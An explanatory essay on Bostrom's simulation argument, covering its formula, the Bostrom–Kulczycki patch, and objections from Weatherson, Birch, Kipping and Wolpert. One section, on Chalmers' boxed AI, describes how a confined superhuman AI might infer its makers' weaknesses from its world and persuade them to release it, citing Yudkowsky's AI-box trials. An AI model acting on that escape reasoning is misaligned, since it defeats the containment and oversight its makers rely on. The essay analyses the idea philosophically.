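# The simulation argument and the AI in a box: what simulated minds could know about those who run them

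## Simulated worlds, simulated people and confined machines

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that we live in a computer simulation, so that the world around us and our own thoughts are parts of a program running on a machine somebody built. The simulation argument is narrower, though people often confuse the two. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that at least one of three propositions must be true, and only the last is that we almost certainly live in a simulation. Someone can therefore accept the argument and still reject the hypothesis. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), Bostrom calls the argument basically sound and gives the hypothesis a "substantial probability". He prefers not to give a figure, partly because it would suggest more precision than his reasons support.

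People who worry about what a very capable AI might do have considered keeping it inside a simulated world, where its makers can watch it. Anyone who has wondered whether our own world is a simulation has already imagined being in that AI's situation.

### Simulating a world, simulating a mind

A computer simulation stores a numerical description of a system and repeatedly applies fixed rules to work out how the system changes. A weather simulation, for example, holds the temperature, pressure and wind at many points in the atmosphere, computes their values a few minutes later, and uses the results as its new starting point. A separate program draws the clouds on a map, because forecasters can do little with a list of numbers. In *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* (1996), an essay for the magazine Telepolis, the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that a simulation with conscious inhabitants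 would need no such map, because they would live their lives whether or not anybody outside found a way to look.

Suppose first that the computer simulates only the world around a mind. *Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec, 1992) starts with a harness, which already existed in crude form, that feeds pictures to the eyes, sounds to the ears and pressure to the skin, and measures the wearer's every movement. If the harness is connected to a distant robot, the wearer seems to be where the robot is. A program can replace the robot, so that the wearer seems to be in a place that does not exist. If direct links to the nerves then replace the harness and the disused body is discarded, what remains is a brain on life support with a simulated body in a simulated world, the "brain in a vat" of philosophy and science fiction. Because the brain is still biological, a change in the chemistry of the vat could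 disturb its owner's thoughts in ways that no event in the simulated world explains. The film *The Matrix* tells roughly this kind of story, with heroes who have bodies outside the simulation and can wake up in them.

Moravec then extended the thought experiment to the brain. As its parts fail, electronic equivalents replace them one at a time, until no original tissue remains and the person is a pattern that can be moved from one machine to another. The computer now simulates the mind as well as its surroundings, so the person has no body elsewhere to wake up in. The person would not notice whether the machine ran fast, slowly or with long interruptions, because their thinking would speed up, slow down and stop along with everything else. In the *Telepolis* essay, Moravec allowed that an inhabitant might work out the laws of the simulated world by patient experiment, but not the nature of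 the computer or even its existence. He was assuming that the program runs correctly. Inhabitants might learn more if their world had faults or its makers interfered.

Bostrom's argument is about wholly simulated people, so it assumes that a conscious mind could run on a computer, a thesis philosophers call substrate-independence.

### From Descartes' demon to a count of observers

The worry is older than computers. In the seventeenth century René Descartes imagined an evil demon that controlled everything he saw, heard and felt, and asked what he could still be certain of. He gave no reason to think the demon likely, and did not need one, because a bare possibility is enough to defeat certainty. Novelists later replaced the demon with machines. On his website, *The Simulation Argument*, Bostrom lists Daniel F. Galouye's *Simulacron III* of 1963, which Rainer Werner Fassbinder filmed ten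 years later as *Welt am Draht*.

Moravec treated the possibility almost as a forecast. He expected intelligent machines to spread through space and convert matter into computers, and he estimated how much those computers could store. By his reckoning, a human brain takes fewer than 10¹⁵ bits to encode, and a person with a body and immediate surroundings about 10¹⁸, so a city of a million people fits into 10²⁴ bits. The solar system has around 10⁵⁶ atoms. If every hundred atoms held one bit, they could store 10³⁰ such cities. Minds with that much capacity would occasionally think about the human past, and some would recall it in such detail that the people they remembered would live again in the memory. Moravec wrote that even if these minds gave this a minute fraction of their effort, our whole history would run many times over, in many variations. He concluded that the present moment "almost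 certainly is" one of these replays and that we have no way to find out.

That is an argument from numbers, made eleven years before Bostrom's paper. But Moravec moves quickly from the existence of such minds to our being inside one. He does not ask whether his conclusion still holds if intelligent life usually destroys itself first, or if the minds of the far future find human history too dull to replay. He did state two of his premises separately in *Existence as Ascription* (1999): that well-designed minds in computers can have conscious experiences, and that experiences of a rich virtual world can be as vivid as experiences of the physical one.

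Bostrom came to the simulation argument from probability theory. His doctoral research dealt with self-locating belief, or belief about who, where or when you are, and he was separately interested in what future technology could do. He recalls in the FAQ that he spent a couple of years trying a rough version of the idea on colleagues during coffee breaks at conferences. They found it mildly interesting and moved on to other topics. Then one evening at Yale, he saw how to make it rigorous while walking to the gym, and he had the structure by the end of the workout.

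Bostrom wrote a first draft, *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (2001), two years before the published paper. In the draft he equated the probability that humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity with the share of all civilisations at our level that do. In the paper he separates the two, first counting civilisations and the people in them, and then considering what we should believe about our own case. This makes the argument cleaner, because a reader can accept the count and still dispute the belief.

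Bostrom's argument differs from Descartes's because it depends on how many minds are in each situation. Suppose that a few brains somewhere in a vast universe really do sit in vats. You can't be certain that yours isn't one of them, but with billions of ordinary brains for each one in a vat, you have no serious reason to think it is. Now suppose that for every person who lived in an original history, a thousand people just like them lived in simulated ones. Then the better bet is that you are simulated. Unlike the sceptic, Bostrom also starts by trusting what physics and engineering tell us about the world, including computers, and tries to show that these ordinary beliefs give us reason to accept something surprising. His advance over Moravec is more modest. He gives an explicit formula for the share of observers who live in simulations, and with it the alternatives that Moravec had skipped.

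### Levels of reality and degrees of belief

In Bostrom's terms, a posthuman civilisation is one that has most of the technology that physical law and resources allow. The definition doesn't specify what its members look like or when they reach that stage, and Bostrom thinks his argument works equally well if getting there takes hundreds of thousands of years. An ancestor-simulation simulates the whole mental history of a civilisation like the one the simulators came from. It includes everyone's thoughts and sensations, but only as much of the physical world as those people would notice. The simulators are whoever built or runs a simulated world.

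Base reality is the level of reality that no computer is simulating. Simulators need not live there, because a computer can run a program that behaves like another computer, which can run a program of its own, and so on to any depth. If simulated people build their own simulations, reality has several levels, and the people on each level may wonder about the one below. Bostrom leaves open whether there has to be a base reality, but he notes that its computers would have to do the computing for every simulated level, which counts against there being very many levels.

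A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Under Bayes' rule, someone who gets new evidence should multiply their credence in each hypothesis by the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis were true, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

Bostrom's three possibilities are, roughly, that almost no civilisation like ours survives to become posthuman, that almost no posthuman civilisation runs ancestor-simulations, and that we almost certainly live in a simulation. In his 2003 paper he thought it sensible to spread credence about evenly among them, so we can give each a probability of one third and pretend, for simplicity, that exactly one is true. In his FAQ he gives the example of humanity coming close to technological maturity with no clear danger in sight. That would be surprising if nearly every civilisation perishes on the way,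 so, purely for illustration, we can give it a probability of 0.1 under the first possibility and 0.5 under each of the other two.

| Possibility | Credence before | Probability of the good news | Product | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none survive to become posthuman | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.09 |
| Almost none run ancestor-simulations | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.45 |
| We almost certainly live in a simulation | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.45 |

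Credence in the last possibility, the simulation hypothesis, has risen from 33 to 45 per cent without any direct evidence of a simulation, such as a glitch in the sky. It rose only because news about human prospects made one of the rival possibilities less likely. By the same rule, an observation that is equally probable inside and outside a simulation leaves the credence unchanged, and if the simulators are good at their work, most observations will be like that.

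### Machines that design better machines

One route to posthuman computing power is through machines that improve on themselves. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, that machine could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He believed that human survival depended on building such a machine early, and he wrongly expected to see one before 2000. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces the idea to a 1951 remark by the mathematician Alan Turing, that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers",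 and to a paper Good wrote in 1959.

AI take-off is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Good gave a reason to expect that passage but didn't say how long it would take. The philosopher David Chalmers stated the argument more carefully in *The Singularity* (2010) and distinguished growth in intelligence from growth in speed. His example of a speed explosion comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work. Once the designers are themselves machines running on the new hardware, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the whole infinite series is over in four years. Chalmers grants that physical limits rule out an infinite series, but the process could stop far short of infinity and still leave humans far behind. His own version of the argument allows decades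 for each step. It also requires that no "defeaters" intervene, by which he meant disasters, disinclination and active prevention. These closely resemble Bostrom's alternatives to a simulated world, in which civilisations perish, lose interest or are stopped.

A boxed AI is an AI whose makers keep it from acting on the world except through a narrow channel that they watch. Chalmers considered a strict form of this, in which the makers build the AI inside a simulated world, let it act freely there, and study it before deciding whether to give it access to ours. He called the ideal a "leakproof singularity" and argued that it is unattainable, because makers who learn anything from the AI have already let information out, and an AI from which they learn nothing is pointless. Information also gets in. The makers designed the AI's world, so a clever enough AI could study its quirks and draw conclusions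 about the designers. If it could also talk to them, or had read human writing, it might work out how to persuade them to release it. Chalmers thought that a vastly superhuman AI that wanted to leave almost certainly would, while earlier and weaker systems might stay confined long enough to be worth studying. He reasoned from first principles, with little evidence. The only trials he mentions are Yudkowsky's experiments, in which one person played the AI and tried to talk another into letting it out.

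### The people in the box

Bostrom's simulated people stand in the same relation to their simulators as Chalmers' boxed AI does to its makers. In both cases, someone outside chose the laws of the world, can observe what happens in it, and can stop it or rerun part of it. Those inside must decide whether their world is all there is, and their only evidence is how it behaves. Chalmers noticed the likeness. He joked that the AI's search for its designers' weaknesses would amount to an "unintelligent design" movement, and he expected that theology in our own world had something similar.

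The comparison between simulated people and a boxed AI is imperfect. Bostrom's simulators are far cleverer than the people they simulate, clever enough to notice when someone is about to look through a microscope and to fill in the detail in time. The makers of a boxed AI are human, and the fear is that the AI will outthink them. An AI that has read human books also knows a great deal about its makers, whereas we have nothing that we can recognise as our simulators' writing. Chalmers describes an arrangement that takes little computation, in which one process runs the physics of the virtual world and another runs the agents. An AI in such a world would find no brain if it examined its own virtual body, whereas surgeons who open a human skull do find one.

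Even so, the comparison is useful in both directions. It is hard to imagine what a confined AI could deduce about the people outside, and much easier to ask what human scientists would deduce if our world were the box, as in a short story by Yudkowsky. The comparison raises three questions. How likely should we think it is that we live in a simulation? If we did, what could we learn from the inside about the machine that runs our world and the minds behind it? And how much would the answers tell us about an AI that people build, confine and question?

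## The simulation argument, step by step

Bostrom uses simple algebra and one very large number to work out what share of people with experiences like ours would live in simulations. Getting from that share to a belief about whether we are simulated requires a principle about evidence, and most of the philosophical objections are to that principle.

### Counting the simulated

If a universe contains a finite number of civilisations, C, that reach roughly our level of technology, and an average of H people live in each before it becomes posthuman or ends, then C × H people live unsimulated lives at roughly our stage of history.

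Some fraction of these civilisations, fP, survive to become posthuman. Of those survivors, some fraction, fI, are interested in running ancestor-simulations, or at least contain individuals who want to run them and can afford to. Each interested civilisation runs N ancestor-simulations on average, which makes C × fP × fI × N of them altogether. Each one replays a whole history up to the posthuman stage, so it contains about H people. The fraction of people who are simulated, f, is the number of simulated people divided by the number of all people:

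f = (C × fP × fI × N × H) / (C × fP × fI × N × H + C × H)

Every term contains C × H, so it cancels:

f = (fP × fI × N) / (fP × fI × N + 1)

The product fP × fI × N is the number of simulated people for every unsimulated one. Suppose N is a million, one civilisation in a hundred survives, and one survivor in a hundred runs simulations. The product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100, so f is 100/101, or about 99 per cent. Nearly everybody then lives in a simulation, even though only one civilisation in ten thousand runs any. If only one survivor in ten thousand runs simulations, the product falls to 1 and f falls to one half.

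| fP | fI | N | Simulated people per unsimulated person | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 million | 100 | 99% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 million | 1 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.000001 | 1 million | 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 trillion | 1,000,000 | 99.9999% |

The last row has the same fP and fI as the 50 per cent case, but its larger N raises f almost to 1. When N is that large, f can stay low only if fP × fI is small enough to offset it. If N is a trillion, for example, f is one half only when fP × fI is one trillionth, so at least one of the two fractions must be a millionth or less. If N is enormous, then, at least one of Bostrom's three propositions must be true: fP is close to zero (early failure), fI is close to zero (abstention), or f is close to one (a simulated majority). More than one can be true at once, and how close to zero fP or fI must be depends on N.

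Early failure implies that our own chances of becoming posthuman are poor, unless we have some reason to think we are an exception. It doesn't imply that humanity will die out soon. A species could stay near our level of technology for a very long time before going extinct, or technological civilisation could collapse and leave primitive societies on Earth indefinitely.

Abstention requires almost every posthuman civilisation to decline to run many ancestor-simulations, and almost none to contain a rich individual who runs many privately. Bostrom considers whether these civilisations might all conclude that it is wrong to create people who will suffer. He doubts that this conclusion is obvious, since we tend to think it good that the human race exists, and a shared moral view would still need laws that stopped dissenters. Posthumans might also lose the wish to run simulations, because minds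 that far beyond ours might learn nothing from replaying history and might get pleasure more efficiently by stimulating the brain's reward centres. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, argues that abstention is prudent because a civilisation that runs simulations may itself be simulated, and may give its own simulators a reason to shut it down. Bostrom replies on his website, *The Simulation Argument*, that this caution would have to be nearly universal, because if even a tiny fraction of civilisations thought the risk worth taking, most people like us could still be simulated.

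### How large N could be

The argument depends on N being large, which Bostrom supports with an estimate of computing power. The estimate assumes substrate-independence, which some philosophers doubt.

Bostrom estimates the computing power needed to simulate a brain in two ways. The first starts with the retinal tissue that sharpens contrast, which engineers had already reproduced in silicon. Scaling up its computing needs to the whole brain gives about 10¹⁴ operations a second. The second uses the number of synapses in the brain and how often they fire, which gives 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷. Simulating sensory input adds little, because human senses take in at most about 10⁸ bits a second. Most of the surrounding world can be simulated roughly, except for computers, whose users can check results that depend on hidden microscopic events. Simulators might therefore have to track every logic element in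 them, but Bostrom considers our computers trivial by posthuman standards.

For the computer that runs the simulation, he uses a rough published figure of 10⁴² operations a second for a machine with the mass of a large planet. That figure assumes only design principles that engineers already understand. Physical law may allow much faster computers. He cites a theoretical upper limit of 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second for a one-kilogram computer.

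Bostrom estimates in a footnote how many operations it would take to simulate all of human mental history. A hundred billion people living 50 years each, at 30 million seconds per year, gives 1.5 × 10²⁰ seconds of human life. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, that requires 1.5 × 10³⁴ to 1.5 × 10³⁷ operations. Bostrom printed 10³³ to 10³⁶, which is too low by a factor of 15. He therefore claims that a planet-sized computer could run the simulation using less than a millionth of its power for one second, when the correct figure is up to 15 millionths.

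This doesn't affect the argument. At the corrected upper figure, the computer could simulate a human history in 15 millionths of a second, or about two trillion histories in a year. Even if each history took a million times more computation, one machine could still run about two million a year, and a posthuman civilisation might own a great many machines and last for millions of years. The estimate shows that a civilisation with even a slight interest in ancestor-simulations could run an immense number of them, but it can't show that anyone would want to.

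### A gap in the averages

The derivation above uses H for two different quantities, a mistake that went unnoticed for eight years until Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) pointed it out in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*. H is the average population history of all civilisations in the count of unsimulated people, but in the count of simulated people it should be the average for only those civilisations that run simulations, because theirs are the histories that get replayed. Those histories may be unusually short.

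Suppose a universe has just two civilisations. One becomes posthuman after a billion people have lived in it, and runs a thousand ancestor-simulations. The other lasts far longer and has ten trillion people, but never becomes posthuman. Half the civilisations become posthuman, and those that do run a thousand simulations on average, so the formula puts the fraction of people who are simulated at 500/501, or 99.8 per cent. But there are one trillion simulated people and slightly more than ten trillion unsimulated ones, so the true fraction is about 9 per cent. All three of Bostrom's propositions are false in this universe, because becoming posthuman is common, every posthuman civilisation runs simulations, and most people are not simulated.

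Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two repairs. One is to assume that civilisations which never run many simulations don't have astronomically more people in their pre-posthuman histories than those which do, and they suggest a factor of a million as the limit. About 100 billion humans have been born so far. If simulating civilisations have histories of about that size, the others would need to average more than 100 million billion people each to exceed the limit. With a steady world population of 20 billion, that would take five million generations, or around 100 million years. They think this is ample time for a species like ours either to become posthuman or to die out.

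According to an unpublished draft by Wehr, *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments* (2017), the appendix that works through this repair contains an error of its own. The text gives the limit as a million, but the proof uses N divided by a million, which is much stricter unless N is around a trillion. To find the N that the repair needs, suppose that more than 1 per cent of civilisations survive and more than 1 per cent of the survivors run simulations. Then there are fewer than ten thousand non-simulating civilisations for each simulating one. If each non-simulating civilisation has a million times as many people as the simulating one, together they have up to ten billion times its population. For simulated people to outnumber them by 99 to 1, the simulating civilisation must run about 990 billion simulations, which is the figure Wehr proves.

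On the corrected computing estimate, a single planet-sized machine could run 990 billion ancestor-simulations in under six months, so the three-way conclusion survives. But abstaining now includes running too few simulations, so a civilisation that ran a billion would still count as an abstainer. Wehr complains that phrases like "a significant number" obscure this, and that the argument is much less impressive once somebody fills in the figures.

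The other repair uses what we know about our place in history. If you rank everyone in a history by how close their birth was to the making of the first processor that ran at one megahertz, you might come out at number one billion. Any history contains at most one person with that rank. So if you compare yourself only with people who share your rank, a civilisation with ten trillion inhabitants adds no more to the count than one with a hundred billion. You are then counting histories instead of people, and the original formula works again, provided that nearly every simulating civilisation has someone with your rank. In that case, about a million simulations are enough for a 99 per cent majority when survival and interest are both 1 per cent.

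This repair can fail if we know something that sets us apart from simulated people. Bostrom and Kulczycki imagine that civilisations which ever run ancestor-simulations always do so within a year of building their first one-megahertz processor, and shut down any simulated civilisation that takes more than a few years longer. We have had such processors for decades without simulating anybody, so if this were true, we would have evidence that we are not simulated. Bostrom and Kulczycki know of no real evidence of this kind.

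### From a fraction to a degree of belief

Even if we knew that 99 per cent of people like us were simulated, we would need a further step to conclude that each of us should be 99 per cent confident of being simulated. Bostrom takes that step with what he calls a bland indifference principle. Under this principle, if a fraction x of all observers with human-type experiences live in simulations, and you have no information that your own experiences are more or less likely to be simulated than other people's, your credence that you are simulated should equal x.

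Bostrom illustrates the principle with a stretch of junk DNA. Suppose that 60 per cent of people carry a certain sequence, which only a laboratory test can detect and which is unrelated to any observable trait. Until you take the test, your credence that you carry it should be 60 per cent. Carriers and non-carriers have different thoughts and experiences, as any two people do, but those differences aren't evidence about who carries the sequence. Bostrom says the same about being simulated, so the principle doesn't require anyone to have an exact mental duplicate.

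He adds an argument from betting. If almost everybody is simulated, and everybody bets on being simulated, almost everybody wins. He also asks us to imagine the simulated share rising from 98 per cent to 99, to 99.9, and on towards 100. At 100 per cent you could deduce that you are simulated, so it would be strange for your confidence to stay low until then and suddenly jump to certainty.

People often object that we might be living before anyone has made the simulations. In his FAQ, Bostrom agrees that this is possible but asks how probable it is. People in a simulated twenty-first century would also believe that nobody had built such simulations yet. If simulated people are the great majority, nearly everyone who believes this is wrong.

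The principle may look like the one behind the Doomsday argument, which many people find hard to accept. The Doomsday argument asks you to think of yourself as a random sample from all the humans who will ever live. About 100 billion have been born so far. The chance that a random human falls among them is one half if the final total is 200 billion, but one in two thousand if it is 200 trillion. According to the argument, you should therefore raise your credence that humanity will end soon. Bostrom objects that this treats you as a random draw from all of history even though you know which century you live in. His principle applies only to people who lack the relevant information, and nobody has found out whether they are simulated. He and Kulczycki note that anyone who accepts the Doomsday argument could close the gap in the averages by using it against histories with immense numbers of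 people still to come, but they would rather not depend on it.

Infinite universes cause a different problem, because the fraction of people who are simulated is undefined if there are infinitely many simulated and infinitely many unsimulated people. Bostrom set this case aside in 2003 and now proposes using densities. He would take a sphere around a point in base reality, find the share of observers inside it who are simulated, and see what value that share approaches as the sphere grows. He argues that cosmologists need a measure of this kind anyway, because in an infinite universe every possible observation is made by someone, and a theory can predict something only if it makes some observations more typical than others.

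Counting observers can also lead to conclusions that are hard to accept. In some models, the universe lasts so long that random fluctuations of matter produce more conscious brains, floating in space, than evolution or computers do. The reasoning that implies we are simulated would then imply that we are these brains instead. *Freak Observers and the Simulation Argument*, a paper by Crawford that Bostrom summarises on *The Simulation Argument*, concludes that the reasoning must be flawed. Bostrom would rather reject the cosmological models, and he says that cosmologists now mostly treat the result as a reason to reject any theory that implies it.

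The same algebra could apply to planets. Either almost no civilisation learns to make dead planets habitable, or almost none cares to, or we almost certainly live on a planet that somebody else seeded with life. Bostrom allows the comparison but points out that it has to assume a lot, including that civilisations cannot tell whether their own planet was seeded and that creatures like us evolve on seeded planets. People on a seeded planet can also work out the age of the universe, and early on there would have been few older civilisations to do the seeding. Simulated people cannot make this check, because the date they observe is part of the simulation.

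The best-known attack on the indifference principle, the philosopher Brian Weatherson's *Are You a Sim?*, appeared in the same year as Bostrom's paper. Weatherson accepts every step of the argument except the last. He finds five possible readings of the principle and argues that two are false, two are too weak to yield Bostrom's conclusion, and one yields it only with an extra hypothesis that we have no reason to believe. He thinks there are many more simulated people than unsimulated ones, but denies that he should therefore think he is simulated. Bostrom is less committed to a simulated majority, because he hasn't ruled out that civilizations fail early or abstain from running simulations.

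Bostrom replied in 2005, in a paper also called *The Simulation Argument*, that Weatherson had misread the principle and had not dealt with the arguments for it. Part of the exchange concerned externalism, the view that your evidence depends on your actual situation as well as on how things seem to you. On this view, an unsimulated person looking at a hand has the hand itself as evidence and a simulated person does not, even if neither can tell which of them has it. An unsimulated person could then be justified in ignoring the fraction of people who are simulated. But simulated people will claim the same justification, and in a mostly simulated universe, nearly everyone who makes that claim is wrong.

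They also disputed a challenge from "grue"-like predicates, which are properties that philosophers construct to break rules of inference. For example, suppose that 90 per cent of people are simulated, and call a person "crossed" if they are either simulated and not born on your birthday, or unsimulated and born on it. About 90 per cent of people are crossed. If, for every property, you matched your credence that you have it to the fraction of people who do, you would be 90 per cent confident that you are crossed. But you know your own birthday, so you know that you are crossed only if you are unsimulated. You would therefore be 90 per cent confident both that you are simulated and that you are not. Bostrom's principle doesn't lead to this contradiction, because it applies only when you know nothing about yourself that bears on the property, and your birthday bears on whether you are crossed.

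### Evidence that a simulated person could not trust

The argument therefore depends on what we know about ourselves. Birch (2012), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, argues that Bostrom relies on some of our knowledge and discards the rest. To show that N is large, Bostrom uses scientific evidence about the limits of computing. To apply the indifference principle, he must assume that we have no evidence about whether we are simulated, which means that I have no good evidence that I have two physical hands. Birch finds it hard to see how anyone could know more about the computers of the far future than about their own hands. Bostrom can't apply the indifference principle if he keeps all the ordinary evidence, and he can't show that N is large if he gives it all up.

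Bostrom answers an objection of this type in the FAQ by considering two cases. If we are not simulated, our evidence about computing is sound, and the usual reasoning shows that at least one of the three propositions is true. If we are simulated, he says, then simulations are obviously possible and simulated people are the majority, so at least one of the propositions is true in this case too.

Birch knew a version of this reply from the FAQ's 2008 edition, and he objects to its second case. He argues that being simulated doesn't imply that most people are, since the real laws of physics might be so restrictive that our simulators needed a computer the size of a galaxy to simulate one person. The reply therefore shows only that either I am simulated or one of Bostrom's three propositions is true. Birch accepts that this four-way claim is interesting, but argues that, unlike the original argument,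 it sets no minimum for anyone's credence in being simulated. Under the original argument, a person who gives 70 per cent credence to early failure or abstention must give about 30 per cent or more to being simulated.

To show why, he changes the DNA example. You hear that 60 per cent of people carry the sequence, but you also learn that only non-carriers reliably receive the true figure. If you are a carrier, the real share could be almost anything. Unless you already have reason to think you are a non-carrier, you can't trust the figure. If you do have such a reason, you know something about your own case and shouldn't just adopt the population average. Birch says we are in the same position with evidence about computing, because it is reliable only for people who are not simulated.

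Birch argues that simulated people could not even infer that the computer running their world is at least as powerful as the computers inside it. The simulators don't have to build the powerful machines we think we could build. They only have to make such machines seem possible, which they could do by simulating the experiences of one observer.

Birch does find one situation that would suit Bostrom's argument, borrowed from the philosopher Adam Elga. Suppose you learn that somewhere in the world you have a perfect mental duplicate, except that the duplicate is a brain in a vat. You can't tell which of the two you are, but you can still trust your science. You both hold the same beliefs about the world at large, and if one of you formed them by genuine observation, they are true for both. Simulated people could be in this position even without exact duplicates, as long as their worlds gave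 them an accurate picture of what computers can do. Birch sees no reason to expect that, since posthuman simulators might mislead their creations about physics as much as they liked.

Birch's objection is strong against simulations in general but weaker against ancestor-simulations, which are supposed to resemble the simulators' own past. Someone who expects our descendants to replay our history many times already expects most people in those replays to learn roughly true things about physics, and so about computing. That person can't easily claim that a simulated physicist's beliefs would be worthless. Someone with no particular expectations about what simulators do is better placed to use the objection, and can reasonably refuse to derive a number from the simulation argument.

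### Putting a number on it

The astronomer Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, disputed Elon Musk's remark that there is a one in a billion chance that we live in base reality. Odds like that come from assuming that somebody makes simulations and then counting them. To include the possibility that nobody does, Kipping combined early failure and abstention into a single "physical hypothesis", under which no conscious simulations ever exist, and compared it with a hypothesis under which they do.

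He gives the two hypotheses equal credence to start with. Merely finding yourself in some reality or other is certain on both of them, so it leaves the credences at one half each. If the physical hypothesis is true, you live in base reality for certain. If the other is true, and there are S simulated realities beneath a single base reality, your chance of living in the base is 1/(S + 1). Weighting the two cases equally gives:

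Probability of base reality = 1/2 + 1/(2(S + 1))

With a million simulated realities, this comes to 0.5000005. However large S becomes, the probability of base reality stays above one half, so being simulated is always slightly less likely.

Kipping also accounted for the fact that humanity has not created any conscious simulations. He imagined a base civilisation that runs some number of simulations, a proportion of which run the same number of their own, and so on until the computing power runs out. In this model the base reality always creates simulations, so if simulations exist, a reality that creates none must be simulated. The probability that we are in base reality still comes out just above one half, because nearly all the simulated realities create none either, which makes our having created none almost as probable on one hypothesis as on the other. The model treats "none so far"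 as "none ever", although a base civilisation in our position might just not have created any yet.

If people started running conscious simulations, that would refute the physical hypothesis, and the probability that we live in base reality would drop close to zero. Bostrom had likewise concluded that if we ever run ancestor-simulations of our own, that will be strong evidence against both early failure and abstention.

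Kipping's hierarchy also leads to a puzzle raised by the physicist Sean Carroll. Each level contains many more realities than the one above, so most realities are at the bottom, where there isn't enough computing power to simulate anyone. We would then probably live in a world that can't simulate conscious beings, even though the argument starts by assuming that such simulations are possible. Kipping suggests that people at the bottom could still build simulations impressive enough to make conscious ones look feasible, and so would arrive at Bostrom's argument.

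The near-even odds hardly depend on the number of simulations. Once S is large, the probability that we are simulated is practically equal to the credence initially given to the hypothesis that simulations get made. Kipping set that credence at one half because he had two hypotheses. If he had treated early failure and abstention separately and given each of the three possibilities one third, he would have got one third. Bostrom's bland principle was meant to avoid this sort of dependence. It applies indifference only to which observer you are, not to how you divide credence among theories of the world. Kipping does show that a large number of simulations can't justify Musk's confidence unless you are already sure that somebody will make them. Bostrom has been less confident than either of them. Harris, citing a 2005 piece, puts Bostrom's credence in the simulation hypothesis at about 20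 per cent.

In *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, the mathematician and physicist Wolpert (2024) doubts that any such number means anything. A probability needs a well-defined collection of possibilities and a consistent way to divide a total of 1 among them. Here each possibility is a whole universe, and Wolpert questions what the collection would be. He isn't sure that the universes even form a mathematical set. Many discussions assume, sometimes without saying so, that every universe is equally likely, which Wolpert argues is mathematically impossible for the kinds of universe in question. For example, equal probabilities on an infinite list can't add up to 1, because the total is infinite if each probability is positive and zero if each is zero.

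An obvious alternative is to give simpler universes more weight, as in algorithmic information theory, where an object counts for more if a shorter program can produce it. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) uses such weights where Bostrom counts every mind equally, so a simulated mind can count for more or less than a biological one. Wolpert argues that the standard version of this weighting also fails for universes that meet some natural conditions. No one could test the resulting probability either, because no experiment would show whether the odds were good. He rejects the reply that a probability is just a degree of belief, arguing that degrees of belief make sense only where some decision depends on them.

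Wolpert's criticism barely affects the formula for f, because that fraction compares numbers of people within one universe and, if the populations are finite, needs no probability distribution over universes. The criticism does apply to the credences for early failure, abstention and a simulated majority, which nobody can obtain by counting. Bostrom might answer that many decisions depend on these credences. For instance, how much a government should spend on preventing extinction depends partly on how likely humanity is to survive without the spending, and people have to make such judgements even if no mathematician can supply the distribution.

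This also explains why Bostrom's paper does not conclude that we are simulated. As Thomas (2024) remarks, the simulation argument is not, strictly speaking, an argument for that conclusion, though it suggests one. To get there from the formula, you have to rule out early failure and abstention, and Bostrom knew of no strong evidence against either. He recommended dividing credence roughly evenly among the three propositions. In the FAQ, he describes people who accept the argument and say it is obvious which proposition is true, but disagree about which one. He thinks most of them are overconfident. The only combination of beliefs he rules out is the popular view that our descendants will probably run great numbers of ancestor-simulations but that we are almost certainly not in one.

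## Whether people could be software

The formula for the simulated fraction counts only people who have experiences, so simulated histories add nothing to it unless running the program makes somebody conscious. Bostrom assumes that it can. He takes this assumption from the philosophy of mind and doesn't argue for it, though he admits that it is somewhat controversial.

### What Bostrom assumes

Bostrom needs only a modest version of substrate-independence, in which a computer running a suitable program would in fact be conscious, even if this isn't a necessary truth about minds. The program has to copy the computational processes of a human brain in fine enough detail, for instance synapse by synapse. Bostrom accepts that neurotransmitters, growth factors and other chemicals smaller than a synapse play a part in thinking and learning, but he assumes that they affect experience only by affecting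 the brain's computation. If two experiences can't differ unless some synapse fires differently, a synapse-level copy is detailed enough. Otherwise, simulators must copy something finer and use more computation, which posthuman computers could probably provide.

That anything that behaves like a person is conscious would be a much stronger claim. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) describes a tiny machine that shows the difference. It has two memory cells, x and y, each holding 0 or 1. At every step it receives a 0 or a 1 and displays x. Then x takes y's old value, while y becomes 1 if the old x and the input differ and 0 if they match. If both cells start at 0 and the input is a 1 followed by only 0s, the display reads 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. A table that lists the right output for every possible series of inputs would produce the same display.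 But if someone sets y to 0 after the machine's first step in this run, its display stays at 0 from then on, whereas the table has no y to reset.

Someone who thinks the right behaviour guarantees consciousness would have to say that a big enough table of human responses is conscious. Bostrom doesn't have to say this, because such a table doesn't copy the workings of a brain.

### A computed world without computed people

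People often confuse three claims: that the universe is computable, that somebody is computing it, and that a person is a program. A universe is computable if a program could reproduce its behaviour, whether or not anyone ever runs the program. In *Précis of Reality+*, a summary of his book on virtual worlds, Chalmers separates the hypothesis that physical things consist of bits from the further hypothesis that somebody created those bits. The bits might be the lowest layer of reality, with no machine running them.

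Whether the universe is computable does not settle whether a person could be a program. In a fully computable universe, a program might predict every word you say without anyone feeling anything while it ran. And a person could be a program even if some of physics were not computable, as long as brains don't use the uncomputable part.

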